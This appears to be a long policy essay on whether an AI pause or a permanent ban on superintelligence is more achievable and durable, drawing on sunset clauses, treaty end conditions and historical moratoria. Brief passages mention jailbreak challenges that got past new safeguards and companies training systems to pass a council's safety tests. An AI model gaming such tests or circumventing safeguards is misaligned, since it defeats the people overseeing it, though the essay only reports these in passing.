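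Amodei conceded in a September essay that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly backing a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Publicly backing the same policy is fairly weak evidence of an agreement, but the suit may discourage the private talks needed to reach a real one. Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one.

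Antitrust law is an obstacle to voluntary halts of any length. A private agreement never to build superintelligence would probably be harder to defend than an agreement to wait three months, because customers would lose the product for good. But Congress can order either a ban or a pause, and companies are generally free to lobby together for a law, even one that reduces competition. Companies that want to slow down have good reason to ask for legislation, as Amodei did in November.

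### Who opposes even a slowdown?

Some opponents make little distinction between a ban and a pause. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, condemned the Sanders and Casar bill the day it was announced. ITIF (2026) called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" that would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, higher productivity and lower costs for families over dangers it considered largely speculative. It added that China would not stop developing advanced AI just because the United States did.

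The statement did not mention that half of the bill was temporary. All of its objections also apply to a pause, but less strongly, because a pause would delay the medical breakthroughs that a ban might prevent. The think tank wants safety research and testing to continue while companies develop more capable systems, so it would presumably have opposed a bill containing only the pause.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected even to Amodei's November plan. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), he called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. The charge has some merit, because a rich company can afford risk assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a start-up can. Karpf, who thinks AI companies should not police themselves, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow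 down.

But a company that wanted rules only to protect itself would probably also ask Congress to override stricter state laws and shield it from lawsuits. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei opposing both. He wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause.

Sacks's charge fits a broad pause on training better than a permanent ban on superintelligence. A pause would stop challengers from overtaking whoever was ahead when it began, while the largest developers would lose most from a ban.

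AI investors have been willing to spend heavily against demands much smaller than a pause or a ban. The Wall Street Journal reported that Leading the Future, a network of political action committees, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state bill requiring large developers to adopt safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to pause development. Anthropic took the other side in February 2026, announcing a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

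If rules on safety plans and incident reports can attract this much opposition money, companies and investors will probably fight even a short pause. Investors might spend more against a ban, but spending beyond the first $100 million may not make much difference. A split within the industry might help campaigners more, and companies are more likely to split over a limited slowdown than over a ban, which nearly all of them would oppose.

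### A step towards a ban, or a substitute for one?

The slowdowns that companies support could make a longer halt easier. Resident evaluators would give a government some way to check whether a lab had stopped. Lifland's group welcomes the 14-day wait partly because it lets Anthropic practise slowing down in this way. An agency that can lengthen a waiting period or block a training run could in principle halt development for years without Congress voting on a pause. And executives who have said publicly that AI may be moving too fast will find it harder to dismiss restrictions as absurd.

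They could also make a halt less likely. Most voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll preferred safety standards to a ban, and Amodei's plan gives legislators a set of standards that a leading company has approved. A senator could vote for it and claim to have dealt with the danger, even though it would slow the race by only a few months. Albergotti (2026) suggests in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that companies have commercial reasons to back a slower pace, since spending billions to build the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch. If so, they may support a slowdown only while it saves them money.

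Whether these measures are a step toward stricter limits or a substitute for them probably depends on whether the goal is a pause or a ban. Going from a 90-day wait to a one-year pause would be a small change in position for companies, because they have already accepted that government may hold them back when the risk is too high. A permanent ban would require them to give up the assumption behind all of their proposals, that they can eventually build very powerful AI safely. People will also see less reason for a ban if the companies' safety work seems to be going well.

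An incident worse than July's Hugging Face breach could change companies' positions. Altman had been a leading proponent of faster AI development, but within days of the breach he said that companies might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" itself against new capabilities. That is a reason for a pause, but not for a permanent ban.

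## How do expiry dates and end conditions weaken a pause?

A later Congress could repeal even a permanent ban, like any other statute. A pause with a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, could last for decades if they kept renewing it. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, points out that the only formal difference between the two kinds of law is that a permanent one continues if nobody acts, while a temporary one ends.

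A pause with an expiry date ends unless its supporters pass a new law, and passing a law is much harder than blocking one. An American bill normally needs a majority in the House, often 60 of the 100 senators, and the president's signature. Supporters of the pause have to win all three at every renewal, while opponents only have to block the bill at one of them. Under a permanent ban, opponents have to win all three to repeal it, though they need to succeed only once.

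When members of the first US Congress debated whether a law on import duties should expire, Elbridge Gerry argued that without an expiry date, the president or a single chamber could block its repeal. He meant this as an objection to permanent laws, but anyone who wants a permanent ban on superintelligence would see it as an advantage.

### Five renewals or five repeal attempts

Suppose that supporters of a pause have an 80% chance of winning each renewal, and that opponents of a permanent ban have a 10% chance of winning each attempt at repeal. If every vote is independent of the others, the chances of surviving five votes are

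0.8⁵ ≈ 33% for the pause, and 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% for the ban.

| Number of votes | Pause survives (80% per renewal) | Ban survives (10% per repeal attempt) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% |
| 3 | 51% | 73% |
| 5 | 33% | 59% |
| 10 | 11% | 35% |

Real votes are not independent, because many of the same legislators, lobbyists and voters take part each time. A politician who thinks a vote lost the party an election will be more cautious at the next vote. Michigan Public (2019) describes how the belief that gun control lost votes for Democrats grew stronger after Al Gore's defeat in 2000, four years before a major gun law came up for renewal.

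This kind of dependence helps the pause more than the ban. In a simple example, the political climate is either friendly or hostile to AI restrictions, with equal probability, and stays that way. In the friendly climate, every renewal succeeds and every repeal fails. In the hostile one, each renewal has a 60% chance of success and each repeal attempt a 20% chance. Averaged across the two climates, the odds on the first vote are the same as before, but the pause now has a 54% chance of surviving five votes and the ban a 66% chance. The gap shrinks from 26 percentage points to about 12.

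The number of votes will differ too. An expiry date forces Congress to decide whether to renew a pause. Opponents of a permanent ban can wait for a favourable moment to seek repeal, and many Congresses might never vote on it. But opponents have little reason to attack a short pause while it is in force. Gersen asks why anyone would spend political capital repealing a law in its second year if it is due to lapse in its third.

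Leaving out the expiry date won't save a law that has lost support everywhere. Congress passed a bankruptcy law in 1841 with no expiry date and repealed it two years later.

### The gun ban that lapsed

The US assault weapons ban shows how much the default can matter, because Congress voted on both repealing and renewing it. For ten years from September 1994, the law banned the manufacture, transfer and possession of certain semi-automatic weapons and of magazines holding more than ten rounds, though people could keep those they already owned.

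Opponents tried to end the ban early. In March 1996 the House voted for repeal by 239 to 173, according to Voteview's *104th Congress > House > Vote 958*, but the repeal went no further. The White House had promised a veto the day before the vote, in its *Statement of Administration Policy* (1996). In the Senate, the ban's author, Dianne Feinstein, had threatened "the mother of all filibusters", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *House Assault on Weapons Ban*.

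Because the assault weapons ban was due to expire in 2004, its supporters, rather than its opponents, needed a new law. On 2 March the Senate voted 52 to 47 to extend the ban for another decade, Holland reported for the Associated Press in *Senate Votes To Extend Assault Weapons Ban For Another Decade*. The extension was an amendment to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits. The National Rifle Association then pressed senators to reject the whole bill, and they did, 90 to 8, according to CBS News' *Dems Win Shootout On Gun Bill*. The ban expired on 13 September.

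Without an expiry date, the ban would almost certainly have survived that year, because the 52 senators who voted to extend it could have blocked a repeal. Congress might still have repealed it later, since Republicans gained Senate seats that November.

The Christian Science Monitor editorial *What, Assault Rifles Are Back?* noted that the assault weapons ban lapsed despite the objections of police chiefs and 68% of the public. That is slightly more than the 64% who supported an immediate AI pause in the Future of Life Institute's survey.

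To renew the ban, supporters also had to argue about whether it had worked. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons Ban* describes a study for the National Institute of Justice, published a month before the expiry date. The study suggested that wider use of guns with large magazines might have offset any reduction in violent crime. Supporters of an AI pause would have a harder argument to make. If the pause passed without a disaster, they would say that it had worked, opponents would say that there had never been any danger, and the evidence might fit both claims.

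### The tax moratorium that became permanent

By contrast, the moratorium in the Internet Tax Freedom Act became permanent. Congress passed it in 1998 to block new state and local taxes on internet access for three years. Congress then extended it eight times, once for only 11 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act*. President Obama signed a law making it permanent in February 2016, according to Mondaq's *President Obama Signs Legislation Making Internet Tax Freedom Act Permanent* (2016).

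Even this popular moratorium lapsed for 13 months, because one extension ran out on 1 November 2003 and the next did not become law until December 2004. A gap that long is a nuisance in tax law, but during an AI pause it could easily give a company enough time to train the system the pause was meant to prevent.

Renewals also let Congress change what the moratorium covered. The 2004 extension added a common type of broadband but excluded internet telephone calls. Renewing an AI pause would similarly reopen the question of which systems it should stop, and companies could accept another year of the pause in exchange for exemptions.

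The tax moratorium was unusually easy to renew. It saved consumers money and helped internet providers, and the main losers were state and local governments, which have no vote in Congress. Several later extensions were also part of spending bills that Congress had to pass anyway. The politics of an AI pause would be almost the opposite, and more like those of the gun ban, because its costs would fall on a few rich companies and its benefits would be spread thinly and hard to see.

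Still, 80% may be too pessimistic for a restriction that has become an established part of government. In the late 1970s, about half the American states passed laws that would close agencies or end regulations unless a periodic review justified keeping them. Gersen cites the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's judgement that these laws had abolished only trivial regulations. Agencies have staff and clients who fight for renewal, and an AI pause might gain a few such defenders if it had its own regulator.

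### Is a pause with an expiry date easier to pass?

In theory, a permanent ban should be harder to win than a temporary pause. Gersen argues that a temporary law is almost certainly easier to enact initially, because opponents expect it to do them less harm and know they will get another chance to fight it.

Gersen also thinks temporary laws suit newly recognised risks. After a frightening event, people often overestimate the danger and legislators come under heavy pressure to act. A temporary law lets them do so at once and decide again when they know more and the fear has subsided. This is a good argument for a temporary law if a legislator isn't sure whether superintelligence is dangerous. But campaigners who are sure should worry that fear can subside while the danger remains.

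Some evidence suggests that expiry dates help bills pass. In *Sunsets and federal lawmaking* (2015), Fagan and Bilgel studied 1,025 randomly chosen bills from the 2007–2009 Congress. About 13% of those with an expiry date became law, compared with 5% of the others. That comparison could mislead, since legislators may add expiry dates to bills they think are in trouble. To get round this, they used the number of children a legislator had as a source of variation in the use of expiry dates, and estimated that an expiry date raises a bill's chance of passing by about 60%. This method is doubtful because legislators with more children may also be older or more senior, which could affect whether their bills pass.

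Taken at face value, the estimate can be roughly compared with the survival figures above. When votes are independent, a pause has to be 1.8 times as likely to pass as a permanent ban to have the same overall chance of being in force after five votes, so an expiry date that makes passage 1.6 times as likely falls slightly short. In the example where the political climate persists, the pause only has to be about 1.2 times as likely to pass, so the expiry date is well worth having. Whether an expiry date helps therefore depends a lot on how well one vote predicts the next.

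Voters seem less interested in expiry dates than legislators are. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, randomly assigned 1,639 American adults to read about a proposed law on drug overdoses or on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The law was liberal, conservative or neutral, and it either had no expiry date, expired after five years, or expired after five years unless the federal health department certified that it had worked. Neither kind of limit increased support overall. Both increased liberals' support for conservative laws, but not conservatives' support for liberal ones.

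If the same were true of AI, adding an expiry date to a bill from Sanders and Casar would win over few conservatives. That is far from certain, because the participants were paid online workers, the comparisons within each political camp had less statistical power than the main test, and concern about AI does not yet divide Americans by party as health policy does. The experiment also didn't involve legislators, who may care more than voters about getting a second chance to end a law.

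Kysar (2011), in *Lasting legislation*, argues that expiry dates lack the benefits their defenders claim and harm the political process. Underhill and Ayres report that Kysar also thinks expiry dates let legislators extract concessions from interest groups whose favoured policy is about to end. With an AI pause, the policy's opponents would have most of the money. The investors behind Leading the Future could fund a new campaign before every renewal, and supporters of the pause would have to find the money and volunteers to answer it.

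### Using a test instead of a date

When a law's end depends on a test, its drafters must choose whether the law lapses or continues by default. The health laws in Underhill and Ayres's experiment would lapse unless an agency certified that they worked. An AI pause designed the same way would end unless an agency certified that AI was still too dangerous. The prohibition in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement would instead continue until superintelligence was shown to be safe and the public wanted it. If the evidence were unclear, development would resume under the first design and stay illegal under the second.

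*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares several kinds of end condition for a treaty between the NATO countries and China. The treaty would cap the computing power used to train an AI, and the parties would raise the cap in steps as conditions were met. The cap would slow AI development but not stop it, because better data and methods would still bring improvements. The same end conditions could apply to a full pause.

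Finke judges conditions for ending a restriction by four criteria. Accuracy means the condition tracks the real level of risk, even if companies try to meet it without becoming safer or people who want to keep the restriction try to block it. Verifiability means everyone can tell whether the condition has been met. Preservation of sovereignty means a state can still leave if it changes its mind about AI, and precedent means earlier agreements have used the condition successfully. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming that the parties fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

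| End condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
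| Test to be specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

By these grades, having no end condition is better than setting a fixed date on the criterion Finke considers most important. A date is easy to check but has nothing to do with whether AI has become safe. Companies that expect the restriction to lapse can also prepare to resume. A treaty with no end condition could last as long as the danger does, though it might also continue after the danger has passed.

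Progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the only condition with a high grade for accuracy. It is also among the conditions with the weakest precedent. None of the treaties Finke surveyed includes a test for ending the whole agreement once the agreement has achieved its purpose.

The absence of AI-related incidents is a weaker end condition than its grades suggest. Finke acknowledges that someone who wanted to keep the restriction could cause an incident on purpose, and that a period without incidents under the restriction is little evidence of what would happen without it. A global AI project, as an end condition, would let governments control the pace of development directly, but any state whose participation the treaty required could keep the restriction in force by refusing to join.

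Finke recommends a five-year agreement that leaves the end conditions to be decided later. During the five years, a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A party could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest frontier data centre took to build. The notice period should therefore give the other parties time to respond if a country outside the agreement started to catch up.

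This plan shares some of the weakness of a sunset clause. If all the parties have to agree on the conditions, a government that wants development to resume can reject every proposal, refuse the extension and wait. Finke suggests that approval by only some of the parties might be enough, which would make obstruction harder. But a great power might not sign an agreement that let the others outvote it.

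### Who decides that there is a consensus?

The 2025 Statement's first condition, "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence will be safe and controllable, could be accurate, but it is hard to verify because nobody has said which scientists count, how many must agree or who would ask them. A law would probably need a council, and the result would depend heavily on its voting rule. On a council of 20, a 90% threshold would let any three members block superintelligence, while a simple majority would let whoever appointed 11 members approve it. A council chosen on Stop AI's terms, which require members to believe that control is impossible, would never approve it.

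Governments might also be unwilling to let scientists decide. Finke notes that a council could weigh mass unemployment against the risk of rogue AI differently from the states that appointed it, or be more or less cautious than they are. A legislature could keep the final say, but then the condition would no longer be scientific consensus.

Companies would have good reason to try to satisfy the wording of the end condition rather than its purpose. They employ many of the researchers who know most about frontier AI, and could fund others who were inclined to approve. They could also train their systems to do well on the council's tests.

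Finke gives an example of how a strong test result can mislead. Testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of an AI system with new safeguards, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. In a later public challenge, several people did so within five days. A company could have reported the first result honestly, and a council that relied on it would still have been wrong.

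The second condition, "strong public buy-in", concerns consent rather than safety. It would be easy to verify if a law specified a referendum and a threshold, but the Statement specifies neither, or even which country's public it means. An opinion poll would be a poor substitute, because the result could depend largely on how the question was written. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for a ban went from 63% to 21% when the alternative changed.

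If approving superintelligence took three-quarters of the vote, the 30% of Americans who told Bryson Gillette that nobody should ever build superhuman AI could block it by themselves, however safe it was. If a simple majority were enough, companies could concentrate on winning one referendum. They could promise cures or a share of the profits, and ask for the vote when the news about AI was good. None of that would make the system safer, which is presumably why the Statement also requires a scientific consensus.

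### Tests that are too easy or impossible

If the condition for ending a pause is too easy to meet, the pause ends before it has achieved anything. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill, for example, would end as soon as its new regulator was ready. Supporters would then need another law to stop companies that had already resumed development.

A pause that can end only when someone passes an impossible test is in effect a permanent ban. A law might require proof that superintelligence could never cause a catastrophe, and Stop AI thinks such proof is impossible. More modest tests could have the same result by accident. Finke cites a database that recorded 370 AI-related incidents in 2025. If a pause could end only after a year without incidents, it would probably continue indefinitely, because people would still be using and misusing existing models.

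An end condition that is impossible to meet might help a ban pass, since people who would accept safe superintelligence could vote for it in good faith. But the ban would be harder to defend later. Companies would fight it as a permanent ban once they realised the condition could not be met, and legislators who had voted for a pause could fairly complain that the law had promised an end that could never come. Supporters of an openly permanent ban would not face that complaint.

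Avoiding both mistakes is difficult because scientists disagree about how hard it would be to make superintelligence safe. Finke's five-year delay gives them time to find out. A law could instead keep the restriction in force by default and require legislators to vote every five years on whether to change the test. A deadlocked Congress could not then end the pause by failing to act. But opponents would lose the automatic expiry that might have persuaded them to accept a pause.

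## Do pauses tend to become permanent or to lapse?

Some past moratoria have lapsed and others have lasted. Scientists ended a moratorium on some genetic engineering after seven months, while a moratorium on commercial whaling that governments promised to review by 1990 is still in force. The outcome seems to depend mostly on which rules are ready to replace the pause and how easily people can do without whatever it stops. Both factors would make a pause on frontier AI in the United States more likely to end in regulation than to become a permanent ban.

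### What supporters hope and opponents fear

Some people who want a long halt would welcome a short one because they expect it to lead to a longer one. *AI pause*, an essay from mid-2026, argues that many people withhold their support because they think a pause is impossible, and that seeing one would change their minds. It adds that governments would have built the means to enforce a halt, and voters who feel powerless over technology would see that their institutions can control it.

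Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* makes a more cautious case for "building the brakes". Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, wants governments to be able to stop AI development if stronger evidence of danger appears, and thinks even temporary restraint could make a significant difference. PauseAI, a campaign group, hopes to gain supporters as well as the means to stop. It chose a pause as its central demand because a movement needs a clear one, but says its real aim is to build organised support for any serious safety policy.

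Opponents fear the same process, in which a temporary measure becomes a ban that nobody openly chose. One reader who disagreed with *AI pause* predicted that campaigners would first ask for scrutiny of the labs, then for a halt to development, and eventually for a permanent halt. Some supporters of a long halt share this worry. A contributor to *Deconfusing pauses* thought a moratorium of years or decades could be very good, "but only if we eventually lift it".

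The same reader thought a pause had already begun. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, reported that OpenAI was limiting its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer. This restraint followed a recent order by President Trump asking certain AI companies to voluntarily submit new models for review. But the hold on GPT-5.6 never stopped OpenAI from training models, and it did not become a general bar on releases, since OpenAI released a newer model, Astra, in September.

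### Barnett's three routes

In a 2023 online debate, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that a pause could become indefinite. He described three ways this could happen. Governments could write an indefinite halt into law, as many have done with human cloning. They could adopt a temporary pause and keep extending it. Or they could regulate AI so strictly that nobody could develop it, even though it remained legal.

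Barnett's example of the third route was American nuclear power, whose capacity has barely grown since 1990. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the debate, uses the same example but exaggerates it, claiming the Nuclear Regulatory Commission prevented any plant from being built between 1975 and 2023. In those years, utilities finished dozens of reactors that were already under construction. Still, no reactor begun after the late 1970s came into service until 2023, and Congress never voted for a moratorium.

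Barnett expected governments to extend an AI pause by default, because nobody has a method for proving that an advanced system is safe. He doubted that researchers would find one within six months, and thought it might take decades or even centuries. People who feared for their jobs, or who liked things as they were, might also take over the campaign for a pause. The computing power that accumulated during a pause would also make lifting it look more dangerous.

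He put the chance of an indefinite halt at between 10% and 50%. An indefinite halt here means restrictions, imposed by any of the three routes, that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date. The estimate therefore includes bans that legislators adopt openly from the start and restrictions that end after 15 years, so it is not the chance that a given pause will become permanent.

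Barnett thought that maintaining a halt for more than a few decades would probably take a world government and intrusive surveillance, because training an AI keeps getting cheaper. According to Astral Codex Ten, most participants in the debate agreed that a pause would have to be temporary. So Barnett's argument gives campaigners reason to think a pause could last much longer than planned, but little reason to expect it to last forever.

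David Manheim, who favoured a pause while governments set up a regulator, said Barnett had mostly convinced him that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. But he did not believe a policy would stay in place indefinitely once people agreed it was irrelevant. That seems right, but people might never reach that agreement. Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause, expected the question of when to lift it to become a culture war issue with almost no connection to safety research.

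### How "not yet" can turn into "never"

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause could backfire. The last is that a brief moratorium "calcifies into a de facto permaban". Bostrom's 2014 book did much to draw attention to the dangers of superintelligence, but he now emphasises what people would lose without it, because he thinks it could cure diseases and reverse ageing. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this sort of accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. But Bostrom's warning that a pause could become permanent doesn't depend on his enthusiasm for superintelligence, and it is just as relevant to people who want a permanent ban.

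His explanation is a form of procrastination. People often give far more weight to a cost they face now than to the same cost later, like a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water. Suppose that lifting a pause would immediately cost a government 10 units in public fear and political risk, and would bring benefits worth 15 a year later. Suppose also that the government counts anything in the future at half its value. Its choices then look like this:

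Lift the pause now: −10 + 15/2 = −2.5

Lift it next year: −10/2 + 15/2 = +2.5

The government sincerely plans to lift the pause next year. When next year comes, it faces the same calculation and postpones again.

Bostrom thinks the delay could continue even if everyone's preferences were consistent. The people in charge might always be healthy and not very old, so they could wait for a safer superintelligence. By the time they were old or sick and wanted its medical benefits, a new group with its own reasons for delay would have replaced them.

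He offers no evidence that regulators behave in either of these ways. He expects competition to prevent endless procrastination in most cases, because a government that kept postponing would fall behind its rivals. He thinks the danger is greater if a single actor dominates or an international body has broad discretion over timing.

This leads him to rank three kinds of pause by how likely they are to become permanent:

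| Kind of pause | Danger of permanence, according to Bostrom | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The leading developer slows down alone | Low | The pause ends when a competitor catches up |
| A government imposes a moratorium | Higher | The law can outlast any one company's lead |
| Governments agree an international prohibition | Highest | With tight enforcement, development cannot continue anywhere |

Bostrom thinks a government moratorium is less likely to become permanent if officials adopt it for practical reasons than if a mass movement has stigmatised the idea of superintelligence. He is also less worried about a short agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs while researchers deal with urgent safety problems.

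Campaigners for a permanent ban can read this ranking in reverse. An international, tightly enforced pause backed by a mass movement would be the most likely to last, but also by far the hardest to win. The slowdowns that companies have adopted on their own, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait, are the least likely to become a ban, because the leading AI company is usually only a few months ahead.

### What pause advocates reply

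In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, PauseAI accepts that AI development could become taboo or illegal altogether, and that people would then lose its benefits. PauseAI would reduce this risk by stating in advance that development should resume once it is possible to build provably safe AI. It would also restrict only the largest general models, so the taboo would not cover most AI.

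But Barnett expects a pause to drag on because nobody can prove an AI safe, so PauseAI's condition could produce the permanent halt it is meant to prevent. PauseAI's main proposal even includes a case in which governments should "never" allow the training of such systems. The group could coherently answer that a permanent halt is the right result if nobody can ever make superintelligence safe, but that won't reassure anyone who was willing to accept a pause only because it would end.

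Astral Codex Ten responds more persuasively to fears of a permanent worldwide halt. It argues that ambitious treaties usually go unsigned or don't work, and that even people who dislike AI would stop supporting a ban once it interfered with their laptops.

### What happened to five moratoria

| Moratorium | What was paused | Promised end | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Two kinds of gene-splicing experiment | When scientists had assessed the hazards or found ways to contain them | Most work resumed under safety rules from 1975 |
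| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | New US funding for experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | When the government had adopted a new policy | Funding resumed in December 2017, with a special review |
| Nuclear testing, 1958 | All American, Soviet and British tests | After a year, with extensions if talks went well | Collapse in 1961, then a partial ban by treaty in 1963 |
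| Commercial whaling, 1982 | All commercial catches, from the 1985–86 season | A review by 1990 | Still in force |
| German nuclear power, 2011 | The oldest reactors, and longer operating lives for the rest | After three months | A phase-out that closed the last reactors in 2023 |

Conditions strongly favored the recombinant DNA pause ending on time, because the scientists who had stopped wanted to resume and decided for themselves when it was safe enough. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments, such as those that might spread antibiotic resistance or cancer-causing genes. The following February, about 140 researchers met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could go ahead if laboratories matched their precautions to the risk.

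But politicians also let this research resume. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT, and later extended it. A panel of residents then studied the question, and in February 1977 the council allowed the work under local safety rules.

The gain-of-function pause lasted much longer because it depended on a slow policy review, but it too ended with rules, which required federal officials to examine the most dangerous proposals individually before funding them. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension of funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready. The second suspension fits the claim that pausing once makes it easier to pause again, but suspicion that COVID-19 came from a laboratory was probably a much bigger reason for it.

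The moratorium on nuclear testing collapsed before the treaty of 1963, although Barnett counted it as a moratorium that governments later codified. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 and exploded the largest bomb in history the following month. The United States resumed two weeks after the first Soviet test. The treaty followed the Cuban missile crisis and growing public alarm about radioactive fallout. It was narrower than the moratorium because it allowed underground tests, and the superpowers conducted more tests after 1963 than before.

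The moratorium may still have helped the treaty. Negotiators had spent much of it in Geneva working out how to detect secret tests, and they could draw on that work when they returned to the subject. This gives the stepping-stone theory some support, but governments eventually banned only the part of testing they could most easily give up.

The moratorium on commercial whaling comes closest to what Bostrom fears, a pause that becomes permanent. Members of the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7 for it in 1982 and promised to consider new catch limits by 1990. Their scientists developed a cautious method for setting those limits, and the commission accepted it in 1994, but members have never used it to reopen commercial whaling. Lifting the moratorium takes three-quarters of the votes, and many members had come to oppose killing whales for profit, no matter how many whales there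 were. Norway, Iceland and Japan have resumed commercial whaling anyway.

Germany's pause became permanent much faster. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government had extended the operating lives of the country's 17 reactors by an average of 12 years. Days after the Fukushima accident in March 2011, it suspended that decision for three months and ordered the oldest reactors to shut down. On 30 June the German parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022. An energy crisis later delayed the last closures by a few months.

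German legislators chose this ban openly and by a huge majority, rather than drifting into it. But the pause helped by keeping eight reactors shut while politicians decided, and none of the eight ever restarted. Two of them had already been out of service for more than a year.

### Why some lasted

Whether a pause lapses or becomes permanent seems to depend more on the rules available when it ends than on how long governments had promised it would last. Scientists had containment rules for recombinant DNA, and officials had a review procedure for gain-of-function research, so both could let the work resume without seeming to ignore the danger. In Germany, by contrast, legislators who had lost confidence in nuclear power could return to the phase-out that an earlier coalition had passed in 2002.

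The strength of the industry is a less reliable guide to whether a pause will last. Whaling was a small and declining business by 1982, which helped the moratorium last. But there was almost no biotechnology industry to lobby for recombinant DNA in 1974, and that pause ended within months. Germany's utilities were rich and well connected, yet they lost their reactors and had to settle for compensation.

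It may matter more whether people have a substitute for what was paused. Most countries could easily do without whale products, Germany could get electricity from other sources, and the superpowers could test bombs underground. Biologists had no comparable substitute for their experiments.

Lasting moral objections also helped some pauses endure. Many opponents of whaling think it is wrong to kill whales even if their numbers recover, so no scientific finding would persuade them to end the moratorium. Germany had a large anti-nuclear movement for decades before Fukushima. Critics of gain-of-function research mostly worried about accidents, and supporters of the research can at least claim that a good safety review deals with those.

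Given this evidence, an AI pause in the United States would probably end in regulation. Amodei has already outlined rules that could replace it. Polls suggest that most voters prefer regulation to a ban, and that only about a quarter of Americans have a firm moral objection to creating AI. A one-year pause on frontier AI might have about a one-in-five chance of still being in force after ten years, though this is only a guess.

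A halt to superintelligence alone would be more likely to last, because people could keep using and improving ordinary AI instead. A disaster could also change the odds, as Fukushima did in Germany. Having a permanent ban already drafted would probably matter then, since legislators in a hurry tend to use what is available.

The institutions a pause creates may not help campaigners who want a ban. The recombinant DNA pause led to a National Institutes of Health advisory committee that lasted more than 40 years, but its job was to help scientists do the research safely. An AI regulator could similarly spend most of its time approving systems. American nuclear regulation is the main reason to think it might become an obstacle instead. As another reader of *AI pause* argued, a regulator gets the blame for accidents but little credit for the benefits of what it permits.

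### Five cases are very few

If whaling and German nuclear power count, two of the five pauses (40%) became lasting bans. Even if the five were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 5% to 85%.

These cases are far from a random sample. People are more likely to remember moratoria that became permanent or ended dramatically than those that expired quietly, which probably makes hardening look more common than it is. But more examples of hardening are just as easy to find. In 1992 Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium on American nuclear tests, and the United States then went more than 30 years without one. Adding that case would raise the rate of hardening to 50%.

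The 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing is a better guide to an international AI pause than whaling is, especially if governments come to see superintelligence as a military advantage. It is the only one of these cases that required rival powers to stop something each considered vital to its security, and it lasted less than three years.

### When nothing goes wrong

An early pause could also make later ones less likely. Bostrom suggests that if a pause comes too soon, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse another one when it would be useful. Campaigners' later warnings may also be less persuasive if everyone ignores their call for a pause and no catastrophe follows. Carlsmith worries that a badly judged attempt at restraint could cause a backlash without making anyone safer.

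An uneventful pause is little evidence about the danger either way, and an uneventful year without a pause is only weak evidence that campaigners were wrong. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 50% chance that they are right, and that if they are, each year of unrestricted development has a 20% chance of ending in disaster. After a year with no disaster, that 50% should fall to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 44%.

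Voters may react the opposite way, because they bear the burden of a pause but lose nothing when governments ignore a warning. Readers of *AI pause* drew different lessons about this from the COVID-19 pandemic. Some thought resentment of lockdowns had made people less willing to accept restrictions in the next pandemic. Others replied that lockdowns disrupted everybody's life, whereas most people would hardly notice a pause in AI research. That seems true of a short pause, but less so of one that caused a recession, which Bostrom lists among the risks.

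The recombinant DNA pause gives some support to both sides. No disaster followed when the research resumed, regulators relaxed their rules within a few years, and James Watson publicly regretted signing the 1974 letter. But the episode didn't discredit pauses among biologists generally. In 2015 Berg and other veterans of Asilomar joined a call to hold off on using gene editing to make heritable changes in people.

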